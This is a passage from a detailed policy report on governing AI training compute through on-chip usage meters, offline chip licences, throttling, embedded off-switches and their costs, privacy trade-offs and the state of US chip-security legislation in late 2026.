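At least two of these are not legally required in the United States. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), cloud providers there have no binding duty to verify their customers or share the information with the government. If customers can use false identities, a developer could divide a run among several apparently unrelated companies, and nobody would add their jobs together.

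The method could also fail if the parts of a run exchanged almost no data. Seferis and Fist give the example of training sections of a model independently and combining them at the end, which they consider unproven for frontier models. The method is also of little use against a developer that owns its data centre.

### What the log still has to prove

Petrie and Aarne's log could work without a cloud company's cooperation, but they have published only a design. The design assumes that all data passes through an interlock. Some network switches perform calculations on the data they carry, so they would need their own secure processors and entries in the log. Data on a local drive would survive if the operator switched off the chips, so the interlock would have to treat it as outside data unless it came with a certificate.

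Chips without meters could also join the cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that each compliant chip check the others' certificates before working with them. Petrie and Aarne would encrypt the connections, so that only approved chips could read the data. To keep encryption fast, each chip would share one key with all the chips that receive its data. An attacker who broke into any of those chips could then forge messages from the sender and attach a false log. As a partial defence, the sender could occasionally use its private key to sign a fingerprint of what it had sent.

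A single tampered interlock would do the most damage if it controlled the export of a finished model. The owner could send the weights to that chip and have its interlock issue a certificate that left out every other chip's work. An inspector who checked 50 random chips out of 10,000 would have a 0.5% chance of choosing the tampered one. Random inspections are therefore much less useful for finding one tampered interlock than for finding large numbers of altered meters.

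Compute accounting could reveal this kind of fraud. The regulator would add up the operations logged in all the certificates, counting each session once, and compare the total with the chips' lifetime counts. If the chips had performed 2 × 10^25 operations and the certificates covered only 10^22, the owner would have to explain the difference.

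## Can a count enforce a limit on use?

A regulator can find unexplained operations in a chip's lifetime count only after the owner has run them. A usage limit acts earlier. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a meter tracks the chip's work against a licence for a set amount, and a throttling mechanism shuts the chip down or slows it when that amount runs out. The owner then needs a new licence to resume full use. This is usually called offline licensing because the chip doesn't need a connection to the licensor. Someone can carry the licence into the data centre on a disk.

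### Why the chip has to stop by default

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence reports on GPUs but does not limit their use. The customer installs a program that sends telemetry to an NVIDIA website. According to NVIDIA, the program only reads data and cannot change how a GPU operates. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that NVIDIA said on 30 November 2026 it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use the tool to show where their chips are. More than 100,000 data-centre GPUs already use it. But if an owner removed a program like this, the chip would keep running at full speed. NVIDIA could refuse to sell that owner more chips, but the tool could not stop the ones it had already delivered.

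Sending the chip a "stop" command wouldn't be enough to enforce a limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block the command. With a licence, the chip halts unless new permission arrives, so an owner who blocks messages loses the use of the chip.

Suppose 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, are ten days into a 60-day training run when the owner stops sending usage reports. If the rule only requires reports, the chips can finish the run and reach about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If each chip also needs a weekly licence, which the regulator renews only after receiving a signed usage figure, the chips will stop within seven days, after at most another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total will be no more than 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold. An owner who withholds data therefore loses the use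 of the chips, even if no inspector knows where they are.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using this as a "pause button" for AI development. A national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a FLOP quota, and could halt large training runs by declining to renew it. Cooperative operators could instead unplug their chips and let cameras or inspectors confirm it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that an emergency shutdown that also works against unwilling owners would require manufacturers to harden the chips and build in something like an operating licence.

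### Shutdown or slowdown

A licensing scheme can slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. Ansari reports that in the RAND proposal by Kulp and colleagues, the chip's performance falls to 1% of normal. At that speed, a cluster of 10,000 H100s that would normally pass 10^25 FLOP in 29 days would need almost eight years.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) tests gentler methods on a simulated A100. These restrict parts of the memory system instead of the arithmetic units. Cutting the chip's shared cache, which stores frequently used data, to an eighth of its size slowed the large matrix multiplications that process a user's prompt by 80%, but the smaller ones that generate the answer by only 3%. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the smaller multiplications more than the large ones. Each method would need at most roughly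 10,000 extra one-bit storage elements, which is negligible on a GPU. The slowest method took about 80,000 clock cycles to settle, or 57 microseconds at the A100's 1.41 GHz. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a slip.

A selective slowdown could keep some services running while an owner dealt with an expired licence, but it would be a weak limit on total compute. If training slowed by 80%, the 29-day run would take 145 days but still finish. Ma and Forzani wanted to slow a dangerous AI system while people investigated, and they tested inference, not training. A cap on training compute needs a full stop or something close to RAND's 1%.

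### A licence delivered by firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, set out a version that manufacturers might be able to add to chips already in use. The example licence allows one particular chip to run for 10^15 clock cycles, which would last an A100 about eight days. The system works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, secure boot checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware.
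2. The firmware looks for an unused licence in the chip's permanent memory. The licence must have the regulator's signature, the chip's own identity number and a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used before.
3. If there is no such licence, the chip reports an error and does no computing.
4. If there is one, the firmware records its serial number and adds the allowance to the meter.
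5. The allowance falls with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and a chip with several clocks could compare the clocks to detect tampering. But the clock runs even while the arithmetic units are waiting for data, so a licence based on clock cycles limits running time more than the number of operations.

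The design depends on two security features. The chip must reject both modified firmware and older firmware that lacks the licence check. It also needs permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite, because restoring an earlier state would let the owner reuse a licence. A chip without such memory could instead use a nonce to request a new licence every time it starts. Petrie considers attestation, extra meters and evidence of tampering useful but less important.

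The H100 seems to have both essential features. NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the chip, quoted by Petrie, describes secure boot and protection against returning to old firmware. That protection requires secure memory to store the oldest permitted version number. Public documents don't show how much of this memory is free, but Petrie guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence used up one bit and the chip had to last three years, each licence would have to last about 11 days with 100 bits, or more than a month with 30. A regulator would therefore need more time to stop a chip that had less free memory.

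Owners could also stockpile licences. A month's supply would let 10,000 H100s complete a run of 10^25 FLOP after the regulator had stopped issuing licences. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. This would work only if the chip's attestation report included licence use, which might require another firmware change.

Flawed firmware is harder to deal with. If NVIDIA signed and released a version with a security hole, an owner could keep using it indefinitely by declining later updates. Chips already sold have no licence check, so their owners could also decline the update that adds one. Petrie suggests governments could compel the update, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. The US could also make it a condition of favourable treatment for future chip exports.

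### Has anyone deployed it?

Petrie thought in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and that chips could be running the system within a year. There is no public sign that any AI chip maker has introduced it. In April 2026 Ansari still classed built-in off-switches as "requires R&D". NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that the company's GPUs have no kill switches and should not have them.

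The closest commercial example is Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor. It shows that a chip company can sell hardware whose features depend on a licence. But the owner of a licensed AI chip would have a much stronger reason to attack the system than an Intel customer, who pays to gain a function, because failing to renew would mean losing the use of the whole chip.

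Proposed American legislation wouldn't require usage limits either. The Chip Security Act is about verifying where chips are. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip security bills that might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The think tank CSIS notes in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that the draft prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process and leaves throttling for a later feasibility study.

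### Thousands of small off-switches

Firmware gives an attacker one main target. The design with thousands of security blocks, which Ansari compares with other meters, avoids this. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains how it would work. Each block controls a simple piece of logic that the chip needs, such as a switch that sends data left or right depending on its address. Each has its own allowance, which follows four rules:

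- It starts at zero when the chip powers on.
- It rises by a set amount when the block receives a valid licence.
- It falls by one with each operation the block permits.
- If it reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

The block generates a random nonce, which the owner sends to the licensor to request a licence. The licensor signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. The owner cannot save the licence for use after a restart, because the block will then have a different nonce. The owner might still load many licences in a row while the chip is running, but designers could prevent this by capping the allowance.

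The circuit that checks a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 of the 40,000 transistors in each block. 10,000 blocks would use only 0.5% of an H100's transistors, but designers would still have to fit them into the chip's layout without delaying its signals. Physical tampering would be harder than with a single switch, because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

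This design limits use without reporting it. Each block sends out only a random number, which contains no usage count or information about the program. The licensor knows how much work it has permitted, which sets an upper limit on what the chip has done. The licensor doesn't know whether the chip used its full allowance, or whether it trained a model or served customers. This protects the owner's secrets, but a regulator applying the AI Act would need other evidence. Petrie suggests that later versions could keep a signed log of the work each block had permitted.

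The blocks' allowances would also be measured in units other than FLOP. For example, a block that controls a data switch would count the packets it passes on, and someone would have to work out how many packets correspond to a given amount of arithmetic. The chip would start to fail when its busiest blocks used up their allowances.

### Dividing up a budget

Suppose a regulator allows an owner with 10,000 chips to perform 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the former American reporting rule. Divided equally, this gives each chip 10^22 FLOP. How long the allowance lasts depends on what the meter measures:

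- If it counts operations and the chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the allowance lasts 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or 289 days.
- If it measures only running time and charges the chip at a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the allowance lasts 10^7 seconds, or 116 days.

With the second meter, the cluster would stop after performing only 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator could allow 289 days of running time to make up for this. But an owner who then raised the chips' average from 40% of peak to 60% could perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50% more than the limit. With a meter that counts operations, the regulator would not have to choose between stopping honest owners early and letting efficient ones exceed the limit.

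A regulator that issued the whole budget at once would have no further control for more than nine months. It could instead issue smaller licences, each covering the work a chip does in a day, a week or a month at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

| Work covered by each licence | Licences per chip for the full budget | Most the cluster can do after renewals stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | About 289 | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
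| 7 days | About 41 | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 30 days | About 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last column assumes that each chip has just loaded one new licence and has no others saved. With monthly licences, the cluster could still complete a run above the EU's threshold after the regulator decided to stop it.

Short licences also reduce the losses from restarts. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip normally loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. A restart halfway through a weekly licence would waste 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1.2% of the chip's whole budget. The regulator can't tell from a new nonce whether the chip lost its old allowance or used it. If the regulator replaced lost allowances on the owner's word, a dishonest owner could claim a power cut every week. The regulator could instead count lost allowances as used, which would be tolerable with daily licences.

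A budget for chips, like a total from meters, doesn't show how the owner divided the work among models. But if an owner's licences for all its chips add up to less than 10^25 FLOP, the regulator can be confident that those chips won't take a new model over the EU's threshold during the licence period. Dividing the budget equally among chips can also interrupt training, because a run in which all the chips regularly exchange results would stall as soon as one chip used up its share, even if the others had plenty left.

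### Keys fixed in silicon

The public key in a security block is part of the circuit, so an owner cannot replace it. The chip also holds no secret key that an attacker could extract. But the manufacturer cannot replace the public key either, even if somebody steals the matching private key or finds a way to calculate it.

Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a common signature algorithm. Someone with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break it and sign unlimited licences. Around the start of December 2026, US officials urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had prompted the advice, although officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

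The algorithm has to remain secure only while the chips are in use, because an old licence contains no secret worth recovering. Encrypted data is different, since an eavesdropper can record it today and decrypt it years later. Petrie estimated in the earlier paper that a hardware version would take two to four years to reach new chips, and planned for five years of licences in the later one. A chip whose design began in 2027 could therefore still be running in the mid-2030s.

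Petrie recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, so that someone who broke one kind could not unlock the rest:

- Some blocks would use quantum-resistant signatures. These generally have larger keys and signatures than ECDSA, so the estimate of 40,000 transistors may be too low for them.
- Some would share a secret key with the licensor. Every block should have a different key, so that extracting one would not unlock others. With 1,000 such blocks on each of a million chips, the licensor would have to protect a billion keys.
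- Some would use no cryptography. The block would store 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to supply 50 of them, selected by the nonce.

Petrie calculates that 100 licences would reveal at most half of the bits in the third kind of block. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 unknown bits, which would take up to 2^25 (about 34 million) attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second. This assumes the nonce selects an average number of unknown bits. If restarting the chip produced a new nonce, an attacker could keep restarting it until the nonce selected mostly known bits. The block would then need to limit restarts as well as guesses.

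Given the recent advice, designing a new chip on which most of the blocks relied on ECDSA would be unwise. The firmware design is more flexible because the manufacturer can change the regulator's key with a firmware update. But an owner who had learned to forge licences for the old key would have no reason to install the update.

### When the licensing system fails

Having thousands of blocks makes an attack harder, but it also makes a false shutdown more likely. If each of a chip's 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly halting in a given year, about 1% of chips would fail each year, or about two a week in a cluster of 10,000 chips. Developers could probably cope with that, since Meta's Llama 3 training had more than eight interruptions a day on 16,384 chips. With a one-in-10,000 chance per block, 63% of chips would fail each year. Petrie expects manufacturers to control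 this risk with the methods they already use for other chip parts.

A failure at the licensor could affect every chip at once. To handle network outages, Petrie proposes making licences last for days and having backup ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or physical storage devices. Longer licences give engineers more time to repair the connection, but they also let a prohibited training run continue for that extra time.

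If the licensor lost every copy of its private key, the chips would stop for good when their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, with the keys held in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without releasing the key. But a thief who stole a backup could issue unlimited licences. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage, although the manufacturer would have to change part of the circuit pattern for each new key.

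Short licences make the signing system harder to protect. Daily licences for 10,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips would require 100 million signatures a day, or more than 1,100 a second. No official could review each one, so a computer would have to approve them. An intruder who took control of that computer could obtain valid licences without stealing the key.

The licensor might also abuse its power, for example by refusing licences to a competitor of a favoured company. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several independent parties. If any two of three regulators can approve a licence, no regulator can issue licences or shut chips down alone. If all three have to sign, stealing the means to issue licences becomes harder, but any one of them can stop every chip. A two-out-of-three rule therefore seems safer against abuse, though it doesn't help if two regulators act together. Ansari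 reports that nobody has built a prototype of such a system or settled what happens when one party fails to respond.

NVIDIA argues that any kill switch creates a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Part of NVIDIA's criticism is about secret controls and would not apply to an openly published licensing system. But the warning about a single point of failure would still apply to the licensor's keys and computers, no matter how many blocks each chip contains.

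A grace period could reduce the harm from mistakes and outages. A chip whose licence had expired could run at a fifth of its normal speed for a week before halting, which would give the owner and the licensor time to work out what had gone wrong. The example cluster could perform at most about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP in that week, roughly a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

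## What each approach costs in time, money and privacy

An operator with H100s can start reporting usage as soon as its staff install NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence program, which is free. A dedicated on-chip meter would arrive years later and only on new chips.

### How long new hardware takes

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimates that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a hardened security module, which would stop a chip from running without approved firmware or a valid licence. The estimate assumes the leading firms make a serious effort and build on features their chips already have. Most of the difficulty is in protecting the module from physical tampering. If the new chips then took four years to come into wide use, the total would be five and a half to eight years.

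Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for hardware built into AI chips, starting when a manufacturer begins active work. They add together two periods:

- one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chip designs
- 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development

The first range is a rough guess, because NVIDIA doesn't publish its design schedules. The second comes from Epoch AI's data on how much computing power each generation of NVIDIA chips provides. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the changeover would finish between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

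The second period would be longer if the growth in computing power slowed. If the total doubled every year, today's chips would provide an eighth of it after three years, but if it doubled every two years, they would take six years to fall to that share. Petrie and Aarne point out that electricity supply might slow growth after 2030.

Even if older chips are displaced from frontier work on schedule, they could still be used to cross a fixed compute threshold. In 2031, a cluster of 10,000 H100s will still be able to perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month, if it is still running. Full coverage would therefore take longer under a law like the AI Act than under a rule that applied only to the largest models of the day, unless the Commission raised the Act's threshold.

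### Faster routes

The other routes are quicker because they use hardware that operators already have or can add.

| Route | Time needed | Who does the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the host computer | Available now for ordinary readings | NVIDIA or another software company | The owner controls the host |
| New firmware | About a year, by Petrie's 2024 estimate | The component's manufacturer | Depends on the chip's existing security |
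| Added hardware | Two to four years, if it is easy to integrate | Possibly an outside company | An attacker may separate it from the chip |
| Hardware built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | The chip's designer | Does nothing for existing chips |

Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on a stronger version of the software approach. According to Petrie and Aarne, the companies use trusted execution environments to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. This gives a verifier evidence about which software ran, but it still depends on hardware that wasn't designed for an untrustworthy owner.

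Secure boot gives firmware some protection, but an attacker with physical access may be able to bypass it. In a "voltage glitch" attack, the attacker installs altered firmware and briefly disturbs the chip's power supply while it checks the firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this can accept the altered firmware. The attacker needs physical access to each chip, so the attack would suit a state with a laboratory better than a company trying to hide its use of thousands of chips.

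CNAS recommends introducing the protections in stages. The US could begin by requiring firmware licences on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling, then require tamper-evident hardware and later stronger protection. That seems better than waiting for a finished design, as long as nobody treats the early versions as secure against a determined government.

### What happens to chips already sold?

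Fleet Intelligence covers only some installed chips, those from NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations. Its integrity check, which uses attestation to confirm that a GPU is genuine and has approved firmware, works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The owner of a Hopper chip such as the H100 can therefore send readings through the service but can't use it to prove that the chip's firmware is unaltered.

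Retrofitted hardware could help with older machines. Besides replacing the network card or management module, Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot. Each tray in an NVL72 rack has eight slots for storage drives, and operators may not use them all. Petrie and Aarne think retrofits could be especially important in countries that cannot buy NVIDIA's newest chips and so will depend on older ones for longer.

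Some chips would never get a meter. In *Part III*, a companion report on international uses of the technology, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that an international body register these chips and check that nobody is collecting them in secret data centres. They would probably exempt consumer GPUs. They accept that some people would still have small amounts of unregistered computing power, but probably not enough to train the most powerful models.

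To apply a FLOP threshold, a regulator could assume that registered chips without meters always run at their peak rate. If an owner's chips average 40% of peak, the regulator would count two and a half times their real usage toward the threshold. This would give honest owners a reason to accept a retrofit without requiring them to replace working chips.

### How much would operators tolerate?

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that extra cost would become a significant burden at 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required the hardware, and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported it. For a $10 billion data centre, these limits would be $100 million to $200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. They are judgements about what buyers would accept rather than estimates of the hardware's cost.

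The more ambitious designs could exceed the 5% limit. Petrie and Aarne put the overhead of encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic at the equivalent of about 11% of the chip's computing power. Protecting only NVLink and PCIe would take about 3.5%. If an operator had to buy extra chips to replace the lost computing power, encrypting all memory traffic would be too expensive for ordinary regulation, but protecting only NVLink and PCIe might be acceptable.

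Distrust between governments would add to the cost. Aarne and Petrie describe a design in which two rival blocs each supply a security processor, and the device locks if the processors' outputs don't match, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's chip. They give the example of overhead rising from 5% to 10%. They think this would not rule out the proposal, but by their rough limits, 10% would need strong political support.

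**False alarms** could cost more than the hardware. If every false alarm destroyed a chip, an operator with one false alarm per enclosure every ten years would lose 10% of its chips a year. Keeping losses to 1% over a three-year working life would require no more than one false alarm per enclosure every 300 years.

Alarms that only pause the work could still be expensive, because a large training run often has to stop when one chip does. If a cluster of 10,000 chips had almost three alarms a day, and each paused the whole run for 20 minutes, the developer would lose nearly 4% of its computing time.

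Sealed hardware is harder to repair. If 5% of chips failed each year and nobody could open the enclosures, a cluster would lose 14% of its chips after three years, and its capacity over that period would average about 7% below normal. Petrie and Aarne say that designers should either allow regular maintenance or build systems that tolerate some failures. For an agreement that relies on evidence of tampering, letting an accredited technician open and reseal the enclosure looks cheaper than buying enough spare chips.

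Governments might not have to pay for development. CNAS suggests that the US offer chip firms "advance export market commitments", such as a promise not to extend export controls to new countries if the firms add specified security features. The firms would pay for the research in the hope of more sales, but the US would give up some freedom to tighten export controls later.

### What detailed readings reveal

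The list in NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* shows how much Fleet Intelligence already collects. For each machine, the program records identifying details such as:

- its name and its public and private network addresses
- the serial number of each GPU
- driver and firmware versions
- the time it last started

It also sends regular readings, which include:

- clock speed, power draw and total energy
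- memory use
- tensor activity, with separate figures for integer, half-precision and double-precision work
- the amount of data sent and received over NVLink and PCIe

NVIDIA collects the data to help customers find faults and idle machines. The data would also suit compute accounting, though the listed readings include no separate figure for 8-bit floating-point work, and the energy total restarts whenever someone reloads the driver. NVIDIA describes signatures for the integrity check but not for the readings.

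The readings could also expose commercial secrets. Two months of steady half-precision activity and heavy NVLink traffic across thousands of chips would suggest a large training run. A competitor who obtained the records could estimate the run's size, how efficiently the developer used its chips and when a new model might appear. A cloud company's records could reveal how much capacity its customers were using. Any network addresses and software versions in the records could help a hacker choose a target.

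NVIDIA has published the program's source code, and customers can save sample output on their own machines to check what it collects. This addresses the fear of hidden collection, but it doesn't limit what NVIDIA, a government or an intruder could do with the records.

### A signed yes or no

A chip could instead calculate the answer to an agreed question and sign only that answer. CNAS argues more generally that a trusted execution environment would let users prove how much computation they had used without handing over sensitive data. Fleet Intelligence's integrity check already works somewhat like this, since an NVIDIA service checks the GPU's signed measurements and returns a pass or fail.

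A series of yes-or-no questions can reveal much more about a chip's usage than a single question. An H100 can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days. A verifier free to choose the questions could first ask whether the chip had performed more than half that amount, then keep halving the range. Seven answers would narrow the total to a range of about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1% of the maximum. To protect the owner's privacy, the chip would have to answer only fixed questions that both parties had agreed on in advance.

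Yes-or-no answers from individual chips are also hard to combine. If 10,000 chips each confirm that they performed less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, the verifier knows only that the total is below 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the real figure could be on either side of the EU's threshold. The meters would be more useful if they added up their counts privately, with a log like Petrie and Aarne's, and signed one answer for the whole model.

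The greater privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. A regulator with energy totals can compare them with a power meter outside the building, but it can't check a signed "no" that way. The chip could keep detailed encrypted records, which the owner would release only if an inspector had grounds for suspicion. The owner would then have to trust whoever decides what counts as grounds for suspicion.

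### The Clipper chip and the fear of a back door

The Clipper chip of 1993 is the best-known precedent for government control built into a chip. It encrypted communications but used "key escrow", which let the government obtain the keys and read the messages. NVIDIA argues that this access made people trust secure systems less.

Clipper's users could also escape the control. Each encrypted conversation carried a field that let officials recover its key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the receiving chip checked this field with only a 16-bit checksum, so a user could forge one by trying about 65,000 values. The conversation would still be encrypted, but officials could not read it. This is the more direct warning for a usage meter, since the person trying to defeat the meter will usually be the chip's owner.

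The comparison with Clipper is weaker in other respects. Clipper's escrowed keys could decrypt private messages, but neither a meter's signing key nor a licensor's key could decrypt a customer's data. A thief could use the first to forge the meter's totals and the second to permit forbidden work. CNAS says that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors.

NVIDIA's objection goes beyond secrecy. It calls a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It says the features for finding or erasing a lost phone, which some people cite as a model, are optional software under the user's control. It also notes that its GPUs are in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, where a wrongful shutdown could be dangerous.

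CNAS's proposal partly addresses this because it would apply mainly to specialised data-centre chips. But the owner of a licensed chip would still need someone else's permission to use it, and a regulator couldn't make the licence optional without defeating its purpose. Whether that requirement is acceptable is a political question.

A meter that only signs usage totals can't stop a chip, so the worry about spying applies to it but the objection to kill switches doesn't. The reverse is true of Petrie's embedded off-switches, which can halt the chip but report no usage. Both objections would apply to a system that made each new licence depend on a usage report.

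A government could also use the hardware for something else later. CNAS sees an advantage in letting officials require the security features now and leave them unused until a threat appears, but a critic could see this as a reason not to install them. Rules in the firmware could limit the risk if any change needed approval from several independent parties, though a government that controlled all of those parties could still change the rules.

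Foreign buyers also have reason to be suspicious because of speculation, mentioned by Aarne and Petrie, that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They propose that rival countries review a meter's design together and justify each choice, so that unjustified choices stand out. They think this matters most for the enclosure, because physical security is less developed than cryptography and harder to verify mathematically.

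### The position in December 2026

NVIDIA has moved towards monitoring its GPUs but has not accepted remote control of them. In August 2025 it rejected back doors and kill switches. In December 2025 it announced an "opt-in, customer-installed" service for monitoring GPUs and repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking technology. On 30 November 2026 it said that foreign cloud companies renting out its GPUs would have to use the service.

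The purpose is export control. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes NVIDIA as wanting to combat "possible smuggling and diversion", and Stanciuc reported that the records will support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that NVIDIA gave no start date. It also cites CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually identify the country, but it might not distinguish Singapore from neighbouring parts of Malaysia.

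NVIDIA has commercial ways to enforce the rule. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA now asks these cloud companies for customer lists before allocating chips, and can take chips back if a data centre runs late. A company that needs the next generation of GPUs would have a strong reason to keep the monitoring program, even though its current chips would work without it.

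The Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law on 4 December 2026. The day before, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had signalled support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three of the bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

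Under the Act, the Commerce Department would have to make rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by location or by inventory checks. Newsroom America lists the options in the draft as facility inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. None of these requires a chip to count its operations.

Chip makers and lawmakers have disagreed about whether even this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's decision to require location checks from some of its own customers makes Foster's account more believable,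 but it is weak evidence of how hard a secure usage meter would be to build. Beijing objected to the three bills for a different reason, denouncing them in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

A new US rule on remote access limits computing capacity rather than use. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to supply Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. If the rule uses the same points as existing export controls, which multiply a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the format, an H100 counts for about 16,000. The limit would then be about 750 H100s, which would need more than a year to perform 10^25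 FLOP at 40% of peak. Officials can apply the rule without measuring what the chips did, as long as they know how many a customer is renting and who controls the customer.

Cloud companies that install Fleet Intelligence to prove where their chips are will also be running a program that collects data on tensor activity, energy use and network traffic. The US government could request those records at little extra cost, without waiting for a new chip, and the readings would be good enough to find many honest mistakes in reported training compute. Who may see the records, how long NVIDIA may keep them and what a government may use them for should be decided before the requirement takes effect.
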